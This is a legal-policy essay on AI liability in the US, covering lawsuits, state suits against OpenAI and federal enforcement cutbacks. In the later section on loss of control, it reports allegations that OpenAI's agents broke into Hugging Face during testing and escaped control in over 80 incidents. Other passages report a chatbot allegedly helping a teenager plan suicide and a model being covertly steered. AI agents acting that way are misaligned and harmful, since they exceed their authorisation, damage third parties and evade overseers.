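Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk at least as much as OpenAI does, yet it opposed the shield. It has been more comfortable with disclosure rules, which it largely follows already and which may burden some competitors more. Its preferred threshold for a catastrophe also resembles the one in state law. A bill it proposed in October 2026 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More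 Than 50 Casualties*. That threshold excludes the injuries that most people are likely to suffer from AI, but excluding them from a safety law does not make anyone immune from claims over them.

Trade groups tend to oppose liability for ordinary harms on familiar legal and practical grounds. At the Illinois hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed treating AI as a product because the technology changes constantly. She added that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment. Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet warned that smaller companies would struggle to follow different state laws, and that some companies might leave Illinois. In Cutinello's account, neither mentioned extinction.

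Lawmakers can also propose shielding developers from liability for present harms without citing catastrophic risk. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish information about their models. Lummis justified the bill by the need for clear rules on professional responsibility. She denied that it gave blanket immunity and said that licensed professionals would remain responsible for their advice, PYMNTS reported. A patient injured by a doctor who relied on faulty software could find it harder to sue the developer, which is much closer to the loss of protection that critics describe than anything in SB 3444.

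## Cases brought under existing law since 2023

Agencies and private citizens have brought dozens of AI cases under laws much older than ChatGPT, and several ended in payments or bans. This is evidence against the claim that existential-risk framing has kept AI firms out of court. But the early defendants were mostly companies not associated with extinction risk, such as a pharmacy chain and a tutoring business. The deflection argument is mainly about frontier developers, and most of the consumer and injury cases against them date from August 2025 or later.

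| Case (year filed) | Defendant | Main legal basis | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC v. iTutorGroup (2022) | Employer | Age discrimination | $365,000 settlement, 2023 |
| Louis v. SafeRent (2022) | Tenant-screening company | Housing discrimination | $2.275 million settlement, 2024 |
| Mobley v. Workday (2023) | Hiring-software company | Age, race and disability discrimination | Nationwide age claim allowed, May 2025 |
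| FTC v. Rite Aid (2023) | Pharmacy chain | Section 5, unfairness | Five-year ban on facial recognition; no payment |
| FTC's AI sweep (2024) | Five smaller companies | Section 5, mostly deception | Included a $193,000 payment by DoNotPay |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (2024) | Chatbot company and Google | Product liability, negligence, consumer law | Confidential settlement, 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI (2025) | Frontier developer | Product liability, negligence, consumer law | No reported verdict |
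| Florida v. OpenAI (June 2026) | Frontier developer | Consumer law, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (October 2026) | Frontier developer | Consumer law | Pending in eight courts |
| Texas v. OpenAI (October 2026) | Frontier developer | Consumer law | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI (November 2026) | Frontier developer | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Pending |

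### Shoppers, subscribers and the FTC

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The FTC alleged that the software was often wrong, and more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. In one five-day period, it sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 shops, all for supposed matches to the same picture. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

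The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid in December 2023, about six months after the extinction statement. It alleged unfair practices under Section 5, saying that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the software's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said the system was a pilot it had ended more than three years earlier. It still accepted a five-year ban and an order to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the case, and the order gave the shoppers no money.

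In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had not tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Three other cases were against sellers of online business schemes who promised that AI would bring in easy profits. The FTC put customers' losses in the largest of these at $25 million or more. The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners opposed that case, and the FTC later set aside its order against Rytr.

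Most of the cases in the FTC's sweep concerned promises of easy profits, which would be deceptive whether or not the seller credited AI, so they are weaker evidence than Rite Aid of how far Section 5 reaches AI. The FTC also investigated OpenAI, a frontier developer. In July 2023, six weeks after the extinction statement, it sent the company a long demand for information about data security and false statements about real people. The demand is some evidence that talk of extinction had not distracted the agency, but it is not known to have led to a case.

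### Rejected job applicants

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, which works out at no more than $1,825 for each applicant.

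This was about as easy as a discrimination case over software can be, because somebody had written an age limit into the program. An employer who gave a clerk the same instruction in 1970 would also have broken the law. Even so, it took a lucky experiment by an applicant to expose the rule.

Derek Mobley's case is harder and could affect far more people. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

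In Mobley v. Workday, Workday argued that it was not Derek Mobley's employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she let Mobley argue that employers had delegated some rejection decisions to Workday, which would make it their agent and subject to discrimination law. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Workday had told her that customers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

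SafeRent's similar defence failed to end Mary Louis's case early but succeeded in the Connecticut dispute over criminal records. The outcomes seem to depend on how much of the decision the landlord kept. A landlord who picks the relevant records and reviews them has a stronger claim to be the decision-maker than one who tells a tenant that the score cannot be overridden.

States bring such cases too. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the attorney general alleged, among other things, that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The iTutorGroup, SafeRent and Earnest settlements total about $5.1 million.

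None of these defendants was a frontier developer. If an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot's developer will be further from the decision than Workday or SafeRent was, and will have a stronger version of the same defence. Discrimination law has cost some AI vendors money, but these cases have not yet established that it can be used against the companies that critics accuse of deflection.

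### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, that October. She also sued Google, where the company's two founders had worked before starting it. Google had recently rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

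The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that the service was not a product. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway denied most of their motion to dismiss. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas in the conversations. She kept Google in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component and knew of the danger.

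The ruling gave other families a way to plead their cases, but it was an early decision by one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it. Conway might also have changed her mind on the speech question after hearing the evidence. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the parties disclosed in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, as had families in three other states. Google, a frontier developer, therefore settled a claim over a chatbot death. The parties did not publish the terms, so the public does not know how much Google paid, if anything.

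Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design of ChatGPT, failure to warn of its dangers, negligence and violations of California's consumer law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) draws on their allegations and describes a chatbot that helped Adam plan his death, wrote a suicide note for him and never refused to take part.

OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. In its answer that November, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid using it for self-harm. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI invoked Section 230 as well, although Altman had told Senator Graham in 2023 that the company was not claiming that protection. A firm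 may change its legal position once it is sued, but this is a fair example of a company sounding more willing to accept responsibility in a hearing than in court.

More families then sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother had sued in California over her daughter's death. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Tech Justice Law had helped to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI before it added four more on 14 October 2026. The California courts have combined many of these complaints into a single proceeding. On 13 October, a mother and her two children proposed a federal class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

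Some claimants are third parties rather than users or their families. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman. OpenAI's terms of use don't bind her, but causation will probably be harder for her to prove than for the Raines, because her husband's death resulted directly from another person's crime.

### The states' consumer cases

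On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, alongside claims under the state's consumer protection statute. Altman is also a defendant. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

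The complaint relies only on Florida law. It cites the federal rule that companies need a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and argues that breaking that rule is an unfair practice under the state statute. A state can enforce a federal standard this way without waiting for the FTC.

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The attorney general alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum would be $200 million. According to the complaint, investors value OpenAI at $850 billion. A $200 million penalty would be large for an AI case but equal to about 0.02% of that value.

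Florida's use of OpenAI's own talk of catastrophe is the most interesting part of its case for the deflection argument. The attorney general cites this talk to show that the company and Altman knew of the danger. He quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Altman's description of the guns, gold and gas masks he had ready in case AI attacked. He also cites a promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might cause human extinction. He alleges that the team got 1% or 2% before the company dissolved it.

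This is fairly weak evidence of knowledge, because a person can believe that some future system will destroy the world without knowing that today's chatbot flatters suicidal teenagers. The broken promise about computing power may not count as deception either, because it probably wasn't material to parents. But jurors may dislike an executive who prepared for disaster himself and sold the product to children.

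Florida's allegations about testing relate more directly to the injuries. The state alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, early to beat Google, and cut months of testing to a single week. According to the complaint, the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed", and employees were dismayed that the company's Preparedness Framework had become an afterthought. Florida is thus using a voluntary framework as evidence in a case about ordinary injuries, though a full review under it would not necessarily have tested long conversations with a distressed teenager.

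On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints and noted that the states share the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. They cite harms including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

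The states suing OpenAI mostly chose consumer law over product liability, and recent cases against Meta help explain why. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling people its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge added $567 million in August. Under consumer law, a state can focus on what the company said and knew, and doesn't have to prove why a particular child died. It also avoids much of the argument about whether a chatbot is a product.

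Like Florida, the eight states treat OpenAI's broken promise about computing power as part of a false appearance of safety, but they seek further remedies. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that, besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, some of them ask courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. People who fear extinction have wanted a restriction like this for years. A judge may well refuse it, because court orders normally have to fit the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot is only distantly related to developing future models.

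Texas sued OpenAI nine days later. Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, put Altman's remark about the end of the world at the top of the complaint. Paxton seeks up to $10,000 per violation and wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT. He also wants a court-appointed expert to approve its new models, which is similar to what Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. Texas is using an old consumer statute to demand testing, whereas proponents of the deflection argument expect a shift from liability towards testing.

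Politics may explain some of the enthusiasm for these suits. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans. Paxton filed his suit during a close race for the US Senate, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Elon Musk, a competitor of Altman's, was helping to pay for Paxton's campaign. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but it means that OpenAI's legal exposure depends partly on who holds office and which company they dislike.

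### Loss of control as a present legal wrong

In August 2026 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman about a break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They wrote that the facts already public suggested OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes (City & State PA, 2026). Bedoya and Khan had taken the position that existing law covers AI in cases of biased decisions and fraud, and the coalition extended it to AI that its developer had failed to control.

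California acted on this position on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and a court can order the defendant to stop the interference and repair its effects.

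Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without adequate safeguards or oversight (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted documents.

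The choice of law avoids some obstacles to holding a developer liable for an unreleased model. Product liability would not easily cover an internal test, because nobody has sold or distributed the model. Unfair competition law covers business practices, and nuisance law does not require a sale. The state also does not need to find a physically injured customer. Hugging Face said that five customer datasets had been accessed, which would support only a modest damages claim, but Bonta is also asking the court to act on the danger to critical infrastructure and the public. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Weil's economic argument for liability starts from the same complaint.

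California alleges that OpenAI has already committed a wrong by letting AI escape human control, although the fear of such an escape was supposed to draw attention to the future. The state is suing under statutes that mention neither AI nor extinction. Bonta argues that OpenAI could foresee an AI-driven cyberattack because it had been warning of such attacks for almost ten years. If courts accept this, developers that talk about dangerous AI will find it harder to claim that they did not foresee damage by their own systems. They might respond by taking more care, or by saying less in public.

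No judge has ruled on these claims, and the nuisance claim is especially uncertain. In 2019 paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after California courts held that they had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's precedents favour Bonta more than Oklahoma's would, but he still has to show that experiments inside a company interfere substantially with a public right.

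The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation, and California courts have some freedom in choosing. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so counting 80 incidents against two defendants would give a maximum of $400,000. If the court instead counted every Californian who read a misleading safety claim, a million readers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. A binding order to change its practices could matter more than either.

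### What the firms argued in their defence

No defendant in these cases is known to have argued in court that it deserved leniency because it was working to prevent extinction, or that passing a frontier safety test excused an ordinary injury. The defences were familiar. SafeRent and Workday blamed their customers' decisions. Character Technologies invoked free speech and denied that it sold a product. OpenAI blamed the user's conduct and history, and cited its contract.

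However, one defendant won partly because of its ordinary safety work on the kind of error at issue. In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a summary that falsely linked Walters to embezzlement. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had not believed the summary. The judge also cited evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and found that Walters had not shown the company was careless.

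OpenAI came closest to using a safety framework as a defense when it responded to California's lawsuit, though in a press statement. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had found. Courts don't usually excuse a company because its competitors behave as badly, but the remark may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. California could then reply that OpenAI should not have run the tests.

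OpenAI answered the October suits in a similar way, describing its parental controls and other protections for children and offering to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". It did not mention extinction, and the policies would apply to current products as well as future ones, though a critic could reasonably see the offer as an attempt to change the subject from liability to future rules. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI will probably cite the First Amendment and users' existing problems in court, as Meta did.

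### The cases nobody brought

Existing law can clearly be used against frontier developers as well as ordinary businesses. The cost to those developers is much less certain. Most of the claims against OpenAI are unproven allegations. Settlements such as Garcia's produce no appellate precedent, and when the amounts are confidential, the public can't tell whether firms are paying for the harm they cause.

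In 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few companies talk more about catastrophic risk, but that did not protect it from authors who had good lawyers and a statute that sets damages for each work. Rejected job applicants and tenants seldom have either. A lawyer who took a third of an applicant's share of the iTutorGroup settlement would have earned about $600, so such claims depend on government agencies, charities or class actions that combine thousands of small losses.

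A count of court cases also misses people who never learned that they had a claim. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers that it was using facial recognition, and a job applicant who gets a rejection email has no reason to suspect an age limit in the software. These obstacles existed before the extinction statement. Blaming talk of extinction for the missing cases would require evidence that it made lawyers or officials turn down claims they would otherwise have pursued. That evidence could come from an agency's case files or from a comparison between offices that changed their priorities and offices that did not. The court record contains no such evidence, but it also cannot rule out that some official in 2023 set aside a complaint about hiring software to work on a summit about future models.

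## How federal enforcement changed after 2024

States and private citizens have brought most of the recent cases against AI developers. The four federal agencies that promised in a 2023 joint statement to apply existing law to AI have since reduced enforcement, especially against discrimination. This decline matches the deflection argument's prediction, but it began when a new administration took office in January 2025, and the officials behind it gave reasons unrelated to extinction.

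### What the agencies withdrew

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The main steps after that were:

| Date | Step | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | EEOC takes its guidance on AI and hiring off its website | No detailed reason |
| April 2025 | Trump orders agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases | The doctrine pushes employers to consider race and undermines merit |
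| May 2025 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdraws 67 guidance documents, including advice on credit refusals by algorithm | Guidance should be rare and should lighten the burden on firms |
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan calls for a review of FTC investigations and orders | Some may burden AI innovation |
| September 2025 | EEOC tells staff to close disparate-impact complaints | The April order |
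| December 2025 | Justice Department repeals its disparate-impact rules for programmes it funds | The statute bans only intentional discrimination |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Fifty sets of rules threaten American dominance in AI |
| December 2025 | FTC sets aside its order against Rytr | The complaint did not show a violation, and the order burdened innovation |
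| July 2026 | FTC proposes a policy statement on AI accuracy | Hidden steering of AI outputs deceives consumers |

The EEOC's guidance had told employers that they could be responsible for hiring software they bought from a vendor. Removing the guidance did not change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and a rejected applicant can still sue, as Derek Mobley is doing. But an applicant sees only her own rejection and can't demand an employer's records before going to court, as the EEOC can. When the commission closed these complaints, it stopped helping the people who find it hardest to get evidence.

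The statute behind the CFPB's advice to lenders still requires them to give rejected borrowers specific reasons, however complicated the algorithm, but the bureau is less likely to act against lenders that don't. Its new leaders also tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long court fight.

The Justice Department's repeal probably has the greatest legal effect. Private citizens cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the statute on federally funded programmes, so they relied on the government to bring them. The department funds many police forces. If one of them uses facial recognition that misidentifies Black people more often, and nobody intended this, hardly anyone can now bring a claim under that statute. Critics have complained about biased policing software since at least 2016.

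Trump dismissed Alvaro Bedoya and the FTC's other Democratic commissioner in March 2025. In July, the AI Action Plan called on the agency to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law firm BCLP.

The order against Rytr, the writing tool that could produce fake reviews, was an obvious candidate to be set aside. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had voted against it as a commissioner in 2024. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson thought an unfairness case needed proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because customers might misuse a tool with many uses. This is a respectable reading of Section 5, and Ferguson held it before he worked for the Trump administration. The order had not required Rytr to pay anything, so setting it aside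 cost consumers no money.

The FTC kept bringing AI cases. In August 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had exaggerated how well its software detected AI writing, and sued Air AI over the earnings it promised buyers of its conversational AI. In September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots. Federal enforcement therefore declined much more for discrimination than for false advertising.

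### The proposal of July 2026

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, was meant to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make firms alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, which *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes was almost four months late. Moriarty advised Lina Khan when she chaired the agency.

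The law firm blog post Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers reasonably believe this promise.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without telling them is therefore deceiving them, which breaks Section 5.
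4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough.
5. Obeying a state law is no excuse for undisclosed steering.
6. A state law that requires a firm to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

The FTC does not treat a chatbot's ordinary mistakes as deception, such as inventing a court case because the technology is unreliable, unless the company misled people about how often they happen. The FTC's example of steering is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

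The proposal's main example of a troublesome law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version required companies to take measures against algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado has replaced it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, according to joint comments from three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). Developers must document their systems, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected. The law creates no new private right to sue. If someone sues under the state's existing discrimination law, it divides fault between the developer and the business using the software, and the developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed or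 otherwise provided for.

The FTC worries that a developer facing this liability will adjust its system without telling customers. Suppose a company sells a tenant-screening score in Denver, finds that it rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, and narrows the gap by giving less weight to old medical debts. A landlord who bought the score expected the best available prediction of missed rent. If the score now predicts worse and the company doesn't disclose the change, the FTC could call this deception, and the company could not defend itself by citing Colorado law. The FTC would have no complaint if the company clearly told the landlord about the change.

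In 2023, Bedoya and Khan warned firms about discrimination on the premise that existing law covers AI. Ferguson's FTC uses the same premise, and the same section of the same statute, to cast doubt on a state's attempt to prevent such discrimination. Colorado can also claim to rely on existing law, since its revised act mostly settles how the state's older discrimination law applies to software. How much the premise protects a rejected tenant therefore depends on which existing law officials want to enforce.

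### The objections

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) reject the idea that obeying a state law could deceive anyone. They argue that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including civil rights law, so a firm that checks its software for bias is doing what people already assume it does. This is a good answer if the consumer is the tenant, but less complete if it is the landlord, who might well want to know that the score he pays for has changed.

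EPIC, which co-wrote the Zero Trust AI Governance proposal in 2023, also argues that discrimination by software is itself likely to be unfair under Section 5. It reasons that losing a home or a job is a substantial injury, applicants cannot choose which software screens them, and the benefits do not outweigh the harm. The FTC made a similar argument in 2022 against Passport, a group of car dealerships, alleging that it charged Black and Latino customers more. Passport settled, so no court ruled on the theory. Under EPIC's reading, the firms at risk under Section 5 would be those that ignored Colorado's law, which is the reverse of the FTC's proposal.

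The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that correcting bias makes AI less accurate. Mary Louis's lawyers argued that the SafeRent Score was a poor guide to whether she would pay because it ignored her voucher. If they were right, counting the voucher would have made the score both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy sometimes conflict, but a developer can't assume that they do without testing the system.

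In their joint comments, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its two allies focus on free speech and the limits of the FTC's power. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. They also argue that a vague threat of investigation can make companies change their products even if the FTC would lose in court. As evidence that the FTC would apply the policy selectively, they cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which at one point kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The groups say neither the FTC nor anyone else in the administration acted against xAI over such episodes.

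Both the joint comments and EPIC argue that an agency cannot override state law with a policy statement. The joint comments cite the example of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, which adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005. In 2008 the FCC tried to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements do not give an agency powers that Congress has not granted. The only case the FTC cited on pre-emption concerned natural gas pipelines, which Congress had put under a detailed federal scheme, and no comparable scheme exists for AI.

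ICLE is a more surprising critic because it wants uniform national rules and agrees that excessive regulation harms innovation. But it knows of no state AI law that prevents companies from also complying with Section 5. It suggests the FTC may have meant only that obeying state law is no defence to a deception charge, which would be a much narrower claim.

If a company can satisfy both federal and state law by telling its customers what it is doing, the FTC has to rely on obstacle pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law overrides a state law that gets in the way of what Congress wanted, even if a firm could obey both. Moriarty points out that Ferguson himself called this "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also notes that the FTC ultimately claimed only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent" they conflict, without showing that they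 do.

Moriarty thinks the proposal could backfire on the industry. If a chatbot carries an implied promise of accuracy, it may also carry implied promises to keep users' data safe or to recommend products without favouring advertisers, and a future FTC could enforce them. He contrasts this broad theory with Ferguson's earlier dissent from a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. The complaint is not public, but three states have alleged that Snap called the chatbot safe for children even though it gave advice on hiding drugs from parents. If the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson seems more willing to use Section 5 against progressive chatbots than dangerous ones.

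The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has not become final, as far as is publicly known. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not repeal Colorado's law. A judge would have to decide whether the two conflict, and on the arguments so far the FTC would probably lose. In the meantime, a cautious company might do less about bias than Colorado wants, because it can't be sure which government will take action against it.

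### Why enforcement fell

There are at least five possible explanations for the cutbacks, and they don't exclude one another.

The timing of federal enforcement counts against the argument that existential-risk framing displaced it. The Rite Aid case, the iTutorGroup settlement and the FTC's 2024 sweep all came after the extinction statement. The cutbacks came later, under officials who were impatient with the whole subject of AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If fear of extinction had displaced enforcement, one would expect the people who felt that fear to have made the cutbacks.

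In its AI Action Plan, the White House kept federal testing of frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while asking the FTC to reconsider consumer protection orders. This fits the deflection argument, and critics had predicted roughly this combination. But the White House justified the testing on national security grounds and the review as a way to promote innovation, and did not present one as a substitute for the other.

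The change of administration fits the timing of the fall in enforcement best, since every step came after 20 January 2025. The Rytr case shows how much depended on personnel, because Ferguson had the same objection to the order before and after the election but only had the votes to act on it afterwards. However, the change of administration doesn't explain why the EEOC dropped disparate-impact complaints while the FTC kept suing companies for exaggerated claims about AI.

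Hostility to disparate-impact liability is the most convincing explanation for what happened at the EEOC and the Justice Department, and for the FTC's choice of Colorado as its example. Many conservative lawyers had opposed the doctrine for decades, arguing that it pressures employers into quotas. Trump's April 2025 order on the doctrine applies to employers, landlords and banks whether software or people make their decisions. Hostility to the doctrine cannot explain the Rytr decision, which had nothing to do with race.

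When discussing AI specifically, officials most often gave competition with China, or American dominance more generally, as their reason. According to the FTC, Ferguson said its final policy would advance Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". Officials may give such reasons because they sound better than the real ones. Three days before he signed Executive Order 14365, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful AI chips, which is hard to square with a Chinese lead being his main worry.

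Existential-risk framing may also have played an indirect role through the race with China. Nature's editorial suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages such races. If it does, it may also lead governments to see consumer protection as a handicap. However, promises of economic growth and better weapons also encourage a race, and the Trump administration talked about those much more than about existential risk.

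Industry lobbying is the fifth explanation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. This is one of the clearest examples of a firm offering to let its models be tested in exchange for less exposure to state law. OpenAI justified the request mainly by citing competition with China, not the risk of extinction.

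Altman made a similar case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing on winning the AI race. He called prior approval "disastrous" in response to a loaded question from Senator Ted Cruz about a heavy-handed, European-style system, but he had still turned against the licensing he proposed in 2023. He now wanted a single, light-touch federal framework and said it would be hard to comply with fifty different sets of rules. By 2025, competition with China was evidently a more useful argument than extinction risk for a company that wanted less regulation.

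Lobbying probably did much to put pre-emption on the agenda, although the timing of OpenAI's request does not prove that it caused Trump's order. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the cuts at the EEOC, since AI developers had little to gain from them. The FTC's proposal has both benefits and drawbacks for the industry. Arnold & Porter warned that it creates a risk of enforcement for developers and for businesses that adapt their models.

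Ferguson shares some of the critics' suspicions about the industry. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. These companies are citing safety to seek relief from an existing law. But antitrust law protects competition, and such an exemption would not stop a family from suing over a chatbot.

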